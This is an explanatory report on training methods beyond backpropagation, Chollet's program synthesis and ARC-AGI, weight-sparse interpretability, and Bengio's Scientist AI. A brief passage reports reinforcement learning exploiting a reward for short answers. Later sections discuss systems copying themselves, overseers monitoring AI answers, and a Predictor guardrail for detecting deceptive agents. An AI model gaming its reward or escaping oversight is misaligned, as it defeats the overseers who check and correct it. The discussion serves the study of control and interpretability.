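Later comparisons have been less favourable to evolution strategies than the first. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a gap of 3 to 4 percentage points between them and GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses backpropagation, with GRPO usually ahead. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four tasks separately.

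| Task | Before | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 steps | Evolution strategies, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

They then trained the model on the four tasks in turn. With 300 steps per task, it lost much of what it had learned on earlier tasks, so they used 100. Even then, evolution strategies moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did.

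Nearly all of that movement is a random walk. After T steps, the theory predicts a distance of α√(dT/n). With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, n = 30 and T = 100, this gives 86.6, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3. After 400 steps the prediction is 173.2, and they measured 173.0.

The movement does some harm. Over the four tasks, the MMLU knowledge score fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. But the score on an instruction-following test rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

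This spread is a disadvantage when correcting a model, because a narrow correction may change unrelated behaviour. Qiu and colleagues report one advantage of evolution strategies. When they rewarded short answers, reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless they added a penalty, but evolution strategies did not. They attribute this to evolution strategies rewarding a whole neighbourhood of models instead of one, so a trick that fails when the model changes slightly earns less reward. They tested only one simple task, so the result is weak evidence about more capable models or subtler rewards.

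### EGGROLL's cheaper perturbations

Giving each copy its own random change to every parameter takes a lot of memory traffic. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix needs about 16.8 million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL, which Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, builds the change from two vectors, a and b, which need only 8,192 numbers. The altered layer computes

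(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b·x)

All the copies share the same W, so the chip can process them together and add a small correction for each. For large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster, bringing it up to 91 per cent of the speed of simply running the model. Each change has rank one, so it acts in only one direction, but the sum of many such changes can alter the whole matrix. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that, for a matrix of this size, rank-one changes raise the squared error by 0.098 per cent.

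Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned RWKV-7, a recurrent language model, on Countdown. With the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-parameter version reached 35 per cent with EGGROLL and 23 per cent with GRPO. Using RWKV-7 helped EGGROLL, because a recurrent model has no growing cache and so leaves memory for more copies. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed about equally. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-parameter RWKV-7 from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. There is no GRPO result for comparison, because Adam's records took too much memory.

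Kaya and Hashemi then made EGGROLL faster by testing each change in only one direction, rather than both adding and subtracting it, and comparing its score with the average score of the other copies. In the same running time, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 79.1 per cent on GSM8K's school mathematics problems with the faster version and 71.2 per cent with the original. The two versions scored about the same when given the same number of evaluations, so the gain came from fitting more updates into the same time.

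Pretraining is much harder for evolution strategies. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small character-level model from scratch using only 8-bit integers, which ordinary backpropagation cannot handle directly. With 1,048,576 copies of the model per step, it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size. But it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, a weak baseline for language models. The experiment shows that extra computation can partly make up for scarce data, but not that evolution strategies are a practical way to pretrain a large model.

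### Forward-forward, step by step

Local learning rules still follow a slope, but they give each layer its own objective. The best known is the forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on deliberately wrong data. One training step for a network that recognises handwritten digits goes as follows.

1. The software takes an image of a 7 and attaches the correct label to make a positive example. It attaches a wrong label, such as 3, to make a negative one.
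2. The first layer processes both. Its goodness for each example is the sum of its squared outputs, G = Σaᵢ². If the outputs are (1, 1) for the positive example and (2, 1) for the negative one, the goodness is 2 and 5.
3. The layer converts each goodness into a probability that the example is positive, p = 1/(1 + e^(θ−G)), where θ is a threshold. With θ = 4, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.73, so the layer has both examples wrong.
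4. The loss is −log p₊ − log(1 − p₋), which is 3.4 here. With the ReLU function, following the slope gives the update W ← W + 2η[(1 − p₊)a₊x₊ᵀ − p₋a₋x₋ᵀ]. This raises the goodness of the correct pairing and lowers that of the wrong one.
5. The layer rescales its outputs to a standard length, so that the next layer cannot simply read off the goodness, and passes them on. The next layer then repeats the process.

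The update uses only the layer's inputs x and outputs a, so it needs no information from later layers. The network classifies a new image by computing the total goodness for each label and outputting the label with the highest total.

Hinton's version reached about 59 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) puts this about 35 points below convolutional networks trained by backpropagation, although some of the gap arises because Hinton's network was not convolutional. The paper's own variant reaches 91.8 per cent. On full-size images in 100 classes, it scores 49.4 per cent, compared with 75.6 per cent for a different network trained by backpropagation. The largest test is on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025) report 51.6 per cent accuracy on it in *Adaptive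 Spatial Goodness Encoding*, or 75.2 per cent when any of five guesses can be right.

Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, give two reasons for the gap. All the layers learn at once, so each trains on inputs that keep changing as the layer below learns. The outputs for different images also become more alike in deeper layers, which leaves those layers little to learn from. Their proof gives only an upper bound on the error from changing inputs, but in experiments the loss did fall quickly and then level off. Forward-forward can also be slow. In *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025), a small network trained with it took over 400 seconds to reach an accuracy that took under 100 seconds with backpropagation.

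A compromise is to use backpropagation within blocks of layers but not between them. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) divides a transformer into such blocks and gives each one a small extra network with its own loss. Chips then send activations forwards without waiting for errors to come back. *SOLO* (2026) applies local learning to pretraining language models with a billion parameters, a much larger scale than the pure forward-forward results.

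### Networks that settle

Predictive coding began as a theory of the brain. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network's energy is the total squared error of these predictions:

E = ½ Σₗ ‖zₗ − f(Wₗzₗ₋₁)‖²

During training, the software fixes the first layer's activity z₀ to the input and the last layer's to the correct answer. The activities of the layers in between adjust until the energy stops falling, which spreads the error from layer to layer. Each layer then changes its weights to reduce its own prediction error. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) trained networks of up to 128 layers this way with competitive results, but only on simple classification tasks.

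Equilibrium propagation (Scellier and Bengio, 2016) also uses an energy function but lets the network settle twice. The output is free the first time, and the second time a weak force of strength β pulls it towards the correct answer. The difference between the two settled states gives the gradient.

In a network with one weight w, one output s and energy ½(s − wx)², the output settles at 2 when x = 1 and w = 2. If the correct answer is 5, the ideal change to the weight is proportional to 5 − 2 = 3. Pulling the output towards 5 with strength β = 0.1 moves it to (2 + 0.5)/1.1 = 2.27. Dividing this movement by β gives 2.7 instead of 3 because the pull is not infinitely weak. Pushing the output away from 5 with the same strength moves it to 1.67, and dividing the difference between the pulled and pushed outputs by 2β gives 3.03.

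In deep networks these small errors add up. Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets*, found that the errors had kept the method from working on anything harder than handwritten digits, and that cancelling them made deep convolutional networks trainable. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, combined the two methods in a 10-layer network. Its error rate was 13.2 per cent, against 12.2 for backpropagation, counting an answer as wrong only if all five guesses missed. That is much closer to backpropagation than forward-forward has come on ImageNet, but ten layers is shallow by current standards, and no comparable result exists for a large language model.

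### Chips that cannot run a backward pass

None of these local rules has a clear advantage over backpropagation on today's graphics chips, which are built for the matrix arithmetic that backpropagation uses. This is another example of the hardware lottery. The case for local rules is stronger on chips that work differently.

Analog chips compute with physical quantities. A resistor multiplies a voltage by its conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up, so a grid of resistors can multiply a vector by a matrix without fetching parameters from memory. This could save a lot of energy. But real resistors differ slightly from their specifications, so a backward pass calculated from the specifications would give the gradient of a slightly different network.

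Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, communicate in brief spikes. A spike either happens or does not, so it has no useful slope. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* notes that the most scalable spiking networks use an invented smooth slope instead, which brings back most of backpropagation. Thermodynamic chips use random fluctuations in their circuits to draw samples, so a backward pass cannot exactly retrace what happened.

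Equilibrium propagation suits analog hardware because the same circuit settles in both phases, so its imperfections affect both measurements and become part of the network that learns. Forward-forward can tolerate an unknown component between two layers because no error passes back through it. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) adapts it to units that randomly output 0 or 1, so noise is part of the design. Evolution strategies work with any device that produces a score, but training a large one from scratch would take an enormous number of trials.

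Kerjan and colleagues suggest that physical systems now limit the scaling of equilibrium propagation more than the method does. Their ImageNet result supports the view that the method can scale, but the energy savings of a large analog learner are still only predicted.

### Mortal computation

If a chip learns to use its own imperfections, its parameters may be useless on any other chip. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes the trade-off as giving up the ability to copy a trained system to millions of machines in exchange for large energy savings. Some analog chips would not be mortal, because engineers might be able to read out their parameters and adjust them for another chip, with some loss of accuracy.

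Developers now rely on copying a model's parameters. They train on thousands of chips that hold the same parameters and combine their gradients, then serve the result from thousands more. Mortal devices could share knowledge only by teaching, with one learning to imitate another's answers. Distillation already works this way, but it transfers much less information per example than copying does, and the student may not learn behaviour that the examples don't show.

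Mortal devices would also be harder to inspect. Interpretability researchers now read exact activations, change one and run the model again. On a mortal device they would have to measure currents or voltages with limited precision, and the device's state might change between runs. If something went wrong, operators would have no saved version to restore.

Testing would change most. Each device would need its own tests, as would each copy of a model that keeps learning, and these tests could not run on thousands of copies at once. The results might also go out of date as components aged or warmed up. A manufacturer could test a sample of devices, as with other physical products, but devices that learned separately would probably vary more than parts from one production line.

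The same property would physically prevent a thief from stealing such a system by downloading a file, and would prevent the system from copying itself to another server. It could still teach another system through its answers, so overseers would have to monitor those answers.

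## Replacing fitted parameters with programs

Evolution strategies and forward-forward change how training finds a network's parameters, but the result is still a network. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles and the deep-learning library Keras, wants learning to produce a program instead. Chollet left Google to work on this and now runs the lab Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier.

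### Curves and rules

Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, describes a neural network as a large parametric curve. Training adjusts the curve to fit the examples, and the network handles a new case by interpolating between them. This works when the new case resembles the training data. A program encodes a rule, which can hold far outside the examples it was derived from.

According to the textbook, a network needs a huge number of examples to learn to sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained to sort ten, whereas a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length. Networks do better at perception. A programmer who tried to recognise handwritten digits without machine learning might write thousands of lines and reach 90 per cent accuracy, which a small network easily beats. The textbook therefore presents automatic program-writing as a complement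 to deep learning, not a replacement.

### Minimum description length

Chollet's preference for short programs rests on a principle called minimum description length. The best explanation H of some data D is the one with the smallest total

L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the explanation, and L(D | H) is the number needed to record whatever it gets wrong.

Suppose every whole number from 0 to 1,023 is labelled 1 if it is even and 0 if it is odd, with three exceptions. Listing all the labels takes 1,024 bits. Suppose the even-number rule takes 20 bits in some programming language. Recording the number of exceptions takes 10 bits, and so does identifying each one, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

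| Description | Rule | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of every case | 0 bits | 1,024 bits | 1,024 bits |
| Even-number rule | 20 | 10 + 3 × 10 | 60 |
| Longer rule that also covers the three exceptions | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The simple rule gives the shortest total description even though it is wrong three times, and it would still be shorter than the list if it had up to 99 exceptions. The longer rule fits perfectly, but it takes 70 more bits to state and saves only 30 bits of exceptions, which suggests that it is fitting noise.

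Short descriptions should generalise because there are so few of them that one is unlikely to fit the labels by chance. There are fewer than 2⁶¹ descriptions of 60 bits or less, but 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label the numbers. If the labels were set by coin flips, the chance of any description this short fitting them would be below 2⁻⁹⁶³. The rule therefore almost certainly reflects a real pattern, although the pattern is not guaranteed to continue at 1,024.

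The same reasoning suggests how a few examples can be enough. A 10 × 10 grid in ten colours takes 332 bits to list, so three solved ARC-AGI grids of that size can justify a program several hundred bits long. *MADIL* (2025) uses description length to guide its search for a program that solves these puzzles.

However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The even-number rule is short only if the language makes it easy to test for evenness, so whoever chooses the language's operations has already supplied some of the knowledge.

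The principle does not rule out large networks either. At 4 bits each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take 6.4 trillion bits, while its 33 trillion training tokens take about 560 trillion at 17 bits each. Recording the model's errors would add many more bits, but a huge network can still compress text well. For Chollet's case to hold, much shorter explanations must also exist, and a computer must be able to find them.

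### Why the search is hard

Gradient descent improves a network through many tiny changes, but a program's operations can't be changed gradually, because there is nothing halfway between "sort" and "add". Replacing one operation can turn an almost correct program into one that crashes, so the score provides no gradient to follow. Gradients can still help with part of the task, and *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) describes methods that combine them with symbolic search. For example, search might find the formula "price = a × distance + b", and gradient descent could then fit a and b.

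The simplest search tries every program of one size, then every program of the next size up. *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3* (Fitzgerald, 2020) explains that this doesn't scale, because the number of programs grows exponentially with their size. With 100 operations to choose from, a computer testing a million programs per second would take one second to try every chain of three operations, almost three hours for chains of five, and about 3 million years for chains of ten. A real search also has to try different choices of inputs for each operation, which makes it larger still.

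### Program synthesis, step by step

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, often a few examples. For example, the task might be to find the rule that turns [3, 1, 2] into [6, 4, 2] and [5, 4] into [10, 8].

The designer first chooses a language, here 100 list operations including "sort", "reverse" and "double". A neural network trained on earlier tasks reads the examples and estimates which operations are likely to be useful. The software then builds candidate programs, starting with the most probable, and runs each one. The program "double" gives the right answer for the second example but turns the first into [6, 2, 4], so the software rejects it. The program "sort, reverse, double" passes both, and turns a new list, [1, 7, 4], into [14, 8, 2].

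The network makes it feasible to search for longer programs. If it narrows each choice to three operations, there are 59,049 chains of ten, which take a fraction of a second to test. But the search can miss the right program if the network excludes an operation that program needs. If the right operation is among the three 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are available is 35 per cent.

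DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues developed at the start of the 2020s, added a growing library of operations. In its wake phase, it searched for programs that solved a set of tasks. In its sleep phase, it looked for fragments that recurred in the solutions and added them to the language as new operations. It also trained its neural network on solved tasks and on artificial tasks made from random programs. According to Ndea's podcast *Abstract Synthesis*, DreamCoder arrived at map and fold in this way. Programmers use map to apply a function to every item in a list, and fold to combine the items into one result.

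Description length can determine which fragments belong in the library. With 100 operations, naming one takes about 6.6 bits. Replacing "sort, reverse" with a single new operation saves about 6.6 bits per use, and defining it takes about 13.3 bits, so adding it shortens the total description from the third use.

A library also shortens the search. If a ten-operation program can be written as four calls to a library of 150 functions, there are about 500 million candidates, which take eight minutes to test. But with 10,000 functions, testing every four-call program at the same rate would take over 300 years. The search therefore depends more on the neural network that guides it as the library grows.

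### Ndea and symbolic descent

Ndea's stated aims have become more radical. Its Y Combinator profile, *Ndea*, lists a team of 15 and gives its first goal as merging deep learning with program synthesis. In April 2026, Ndea quoted Chollet describing its work as "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", based on a method called symbolic descent. The quotation came from the Lightcone podcast episode *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026).

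Symbolic descent is supposed to do for programs what gradient descent does for parameters. Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of that episode, describes the goal as finding the shortest symbolic model of the data, which should need less data to learn and less computation to run. One possible version would edit a program step by step and keep the edits that reduced the total description length. A program that was right about 900 of 1,024 labels would then score better than one right about 600, so the score could guide the search before it found a perfect answer. The search could still get stuck whenever every small edit made the score worse. Ndea has not said whether symbolic descent works this way.

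The lab has disclosed very little else. Its posts from the first half of 2026 are mostly interviews with researchers, along with an advertisement for a job in search guidance. One interview covers a paper by Ndea researcher Céline Hocquette on making symbolic learning more efficient by breaking problems into relations. The posts include no algorithm for symbolic descent and no results.

At Ndea's launch in January 2025, Chollet gave the lab "a small but real chance" of a breakthrough, The Decoder reported. Summify's summary puts the odds at 10 to 15 per cent. That figure fits his words, but the summary is much weaker evidence than a direct quotation and misspells the lab's name as NDIA.

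### The ARC-AGI record

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test whether a system can handle problems it has not seen before. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old solutions should not help. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (October 2024), Knoop and Chollet argued that deep learning was not enough.

Early results supported them. The textbook estimates that the scale of language models grew about 50,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4.5, yet their score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from zero to about 10 per cent. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 76 per cent at about $200 per puzzle, and 88 per cent at over $20,000.

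ARC Prize's *Results* shows how much has changed since.

| Benchmark | Early score of a language model | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, October 2026 | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 10% (GPT-4.5) | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | About 0% (models without reasoning) | 78.1% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.43% (GPT-5.5) | 5.8% | 100% |

OpenAI has not published GPT-6.2's design, so we can't tell from the model's scores exactly which architecture is sufficient. DeepSeek's published design is a transformer with fitted parameters. Its score of 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 is strong evidence that the existing stack can solve puzzles that Chollet expected to require something new.

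ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The early score in the table comes from ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, written in the spring of 2026. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

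GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one the benchmark supports. The lower score is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher one better reflects what the complete system can do. GPT-6.2's 100 per cent is probably comparable with the higher score.

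Astra also learned the games with little practice. In the set-up with preserved reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

A narrower version of Chollet's argument about data still holds. He defines intelligence as the range of new situations a system can handle relative to the experience and built-in knowledge it started with. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions in each game but not the trillions of tokens on which a frontier model may have trained beforehand. A system that achieved the same scores from far less data would support Chollet's claim, but none exists yet.

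Small symbolic systems can solve some puzzles without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, which uses evolutionary search to find the program that best compresses each puzzle. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.53 per cent on the competition's leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 24 per cent in 2025, though on a different hidden set of puzzles. AlexNot relies on pattern-matchers for concepts such as movement and counting, so part of its efficiency comes from knowledge people supplied. Case and Danger do not want AI to return to purely symbolic methods.

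In a survey of experts that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. But the survey predates most of the scores above. Its question was also about scaling, so someone who doubted scaling could still expect a better architecture or training method to succeed without replacing fitted parameters.

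### Language models that write and test programs

Chollet explained o3 as a search through possible chains of thought, which act as programs written in ordinary language. He saw a weakness in this, because a computer cannot run such a program and check the result. Another model has to evaluate it, and that evaluation may be wrong.

Language models now often avoid this problem by writing real code. In a separate ARC-AGI-3 test, Astra had a sandbox where it could run programs. For a maze game, it began with a navigation program, then added programs for combat and moving guards. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This is the cycle of program synthesis, with a language model proposing the programs. The cycle also produced a small library for the game. Chollet and colleagues call the repeated revision of a program for one task a "refinement loop", and say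 it was the defining theme of the 2025 competition.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that such systems vindicate the symbolic tradition. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose leaked source contains a long piece of conventional code around the language model. He concludes that Claude Code is better because of this combination, not because of scaling. The leak shows that Anthropic found conventional code useful, but settling whether the combination or scaling explains the improvement would require testing the same software with weaker and stronger models.

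These agents weaken the case for a new foundation, even if Chollet was right that search and executable programs were missing. Developers added both on top of a trained network, without giving up gradient descent or the hardware built for it. Ndea would have to offer something this combination lacks, such as learning from much less data or running at a tiny fraction of the cost. A library that grows across tasks may not be enough, because an agent can already save and reuse its code.

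### Reading and repairing a learned program

A short program is much easier to oversee than a network. Anyone who knows the operations can read "sort, reverse, double", predict what it will do to a new list and change one step without altering the others. The language also limits what a program can do, so a search restricted to list operations cannot produce one that deletes a file or sends a message. Short programs are also well suited to formal proofs about their behaviour.

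These advantages shrink as the library grows. A compression method adds a function because it saves bits, whether or not the function matches an idea people recognise. The shortest version of a program may also be harder to follow than a longer one. With 10,000 learned functions that call one another, a reader could need to trace dozens of definitions to work out what a new program does, even if each line is easy to read.

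Symbolic code can be hard to follow even without a learned library. Marcus's example, the central part of Claude Code, has 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep, and he calls the code a mess. Engineers can still search it, test parts of it and trace a failure to a particular line, which they cannot do with a network's parameters.

Fixing a shared function repairs every program that calls it, but can break programs that depend on the error. Chollet's textbook imagines a global library that all AI systems contribute to, so a faulty or malicious function could spread widely. Operators would at least have a record of each addition, and could review a function before accepting it and list the programs that use it. An update to a network's parameters isn't divided into separate functions that can be reviewed and traced in this way.

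Some parts would still be opaque. Chollet expects future systems to mix programs with neural modules for perception. A self-driving car might follow the readable rule "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake", but a neural network would have to detect the pedestrian. Someone reading the rule could not tell whether the network misses people in the dark.

Agents such as Astra already offer some of the same benefits, since people can read and test the code they write. But the model decides when to use that code, and Astra's best scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended on reasoning that ARC Prize could not see. In a system built entirely from programs, inspectors could trace every decision through the code, though this might take a long time.

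## Systems designed to be understood or bounded

Chollet wants learned programs mainly because they should need less data, and their readability is a bonus. Other researchers put control first and accept that the system may be less capable. Weight-sparse transformers change a network's parameters so that people can trace what it computes. Scientist AI changes the training objective so that the network has no goals of its own. Guaranteed safe AI allows any learner but requires a guarantee about what the finished system can do.

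### A transformer with most weights set to zero

In an ordinary dense network, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual path. One neuron can take part in many unrelated computations, which makes its role hard to describe. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers whose neurons have only a few connections each (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

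Each training step applies a normal AdamW update, then sets all but the largest-magnitude weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can return later, because the software still computes a gradient for every weight. A mixture of experts is sparse in a different way, because almost none of the weights inside its experts are zero.

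To see how a model performs a task, the researchers wrote 20 simple tests in Python code, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model must choose whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. The software gives each small part of the network, such as a neuron or an attention channel, a switch, and learns which switches it can turn off while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. Turning a part off freezes it at its average value. The parts that stay on form the circuit. In sparse models, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

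The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value, which lets it locate the opening mark and copy its type to the last token. Freezing the rest of the network did not hurt performance on the task, but removing the circuit ruined it.

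Another circuit allowed the researchers to predict a failure. To decide how many brackets should close a list, one model averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 200 give 0.01, less than the 0.05 from one among 20. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would confuse long nested lists with flat ones, and it did get long nested lists wrong. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting behaviour in new cases is better evidence of understanding than a neat diagram. But the researchers analysed only three circuits by hand, picked ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

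In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They counted a rule only if it also held on new text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
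|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on Python | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparsity helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no reliable rule. Even where a rule exists, it describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

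### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. That is a compute-equivalent gain of 0.01 to 0.001. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. At the current ratio, training a sparse model of that ability would take about 3 to 30 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining.

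Part of the penalty comes from the chips. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on its matrix circuits but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. The matrix circuits need weights in regular blocks, and scattered non-zero weights don't fit them. Software that skips the zeros can be worthwhile when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights are non-zero, but training still computes gradients for every weight. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to narrow the gap but not to close it. Even a purpose-built chip would need extra wiring to route each weight separately.

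Size is also a problem, because it remains difficult to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token. Adding weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed made models both more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

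Mixing sparse and dense parts may reduce the drawbacks of sparsity. Drori's 2026 model has a sparse core and a dense output layer, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that this design loses less capability than a fully sparse one. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model to mirror an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal vectors. When they reversed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. These models had only four layers, but the method suggests that a developer could limit the drawbacks by building a sparse replica for one important subject, such as deception, and keeping the dense model for everything else.

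### Scientist AI

Sparse weights make a network easier to inspect but don't change its objective. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the danger comes from the objective. Predicting human text teaches a model to imitate people, including their goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for the effects of its answers. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop an alternative. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act and goal-directedness. It proposes a system that is intelligent but limited in the other two.

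The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't define how much of the world the model should cover, including whether it covers people's minds and societies. This matters because many serious harms depend on how people react.

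*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design. Its central part, the Predictor, is a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a context. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions and all the evidence. The starting assumptions could favour causal theories with short descriptions, much as Chollet favours short programs.

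The training data needs relabelling first. Measurements, program outputs and proven results go in as facts, and almost everything else goes in as a record of who said what. Suppose an inspector writes that a bridge is unsafe. The Predictor learns that the inspector wrote this, and treats the bridge's safety as an unknown. If 10 per cent of bridges are unsafe, and inspectors write such warnings about 90 per cent of unsafe bridges and 20 per cent of safe ones, the probability that this one is unsafe is

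(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

A next-word model would instead learn what an inspector is likely to write next.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that could help to answer the question, such as "the cables are corroded". Suppose the Predictor assigns a 30 per cent probability to corrosion, and an 80 per cent probability to the bridge being unsafe if the cables are corroded and 10 per cent if not. These figures imply a 31 per cent probability that the bridge is unsafe (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1). Training penalises inconsistencies between estimates reached in different ways. People can also read the proposed statements, which provide a partial record of the reasoning.

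### The Predictor as a guardrail

The Predictor can also check whether an answer or action is too dangerous. Ordinary software asks it how likely a harmful event H is if the system releases the answer, and how likely H is if the system withholds it. The increase in risk is

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), with logit p = log(p/(1 − p))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. This scale is sensitive to rare disasters, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent counts as much as one from 10 to about 53 per cent.

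In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that the steps would work and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. If the risk without an answer were 1 per cent, answering would raise the log-odds of harm by −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, so the software would withhold the answer.

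Checking answers one at a time can miss a cumulative risk. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and the increases added up, a risk of 0.01 per cent would become about 1.5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the whole series of released answers stays within a safe limit. A developer would have to check this assumption for each use.

The guardrail also has to be good enough to judge the system it checks. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio told The Guardian that it must be "at least as smart as the AI agent". *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the untrusted agent, since the Scientist AI would be about as capable and probably cost about as much to run. Bengio and colleagues answer a related objection by saying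 that ordinary, inspectable software can supply the ability to act, with the Predictor supplying the reasoning. This would make the untrusted agent unnecessary, but they leave the design and safety of agents built this way to later work.

### Goals that arise from prediction

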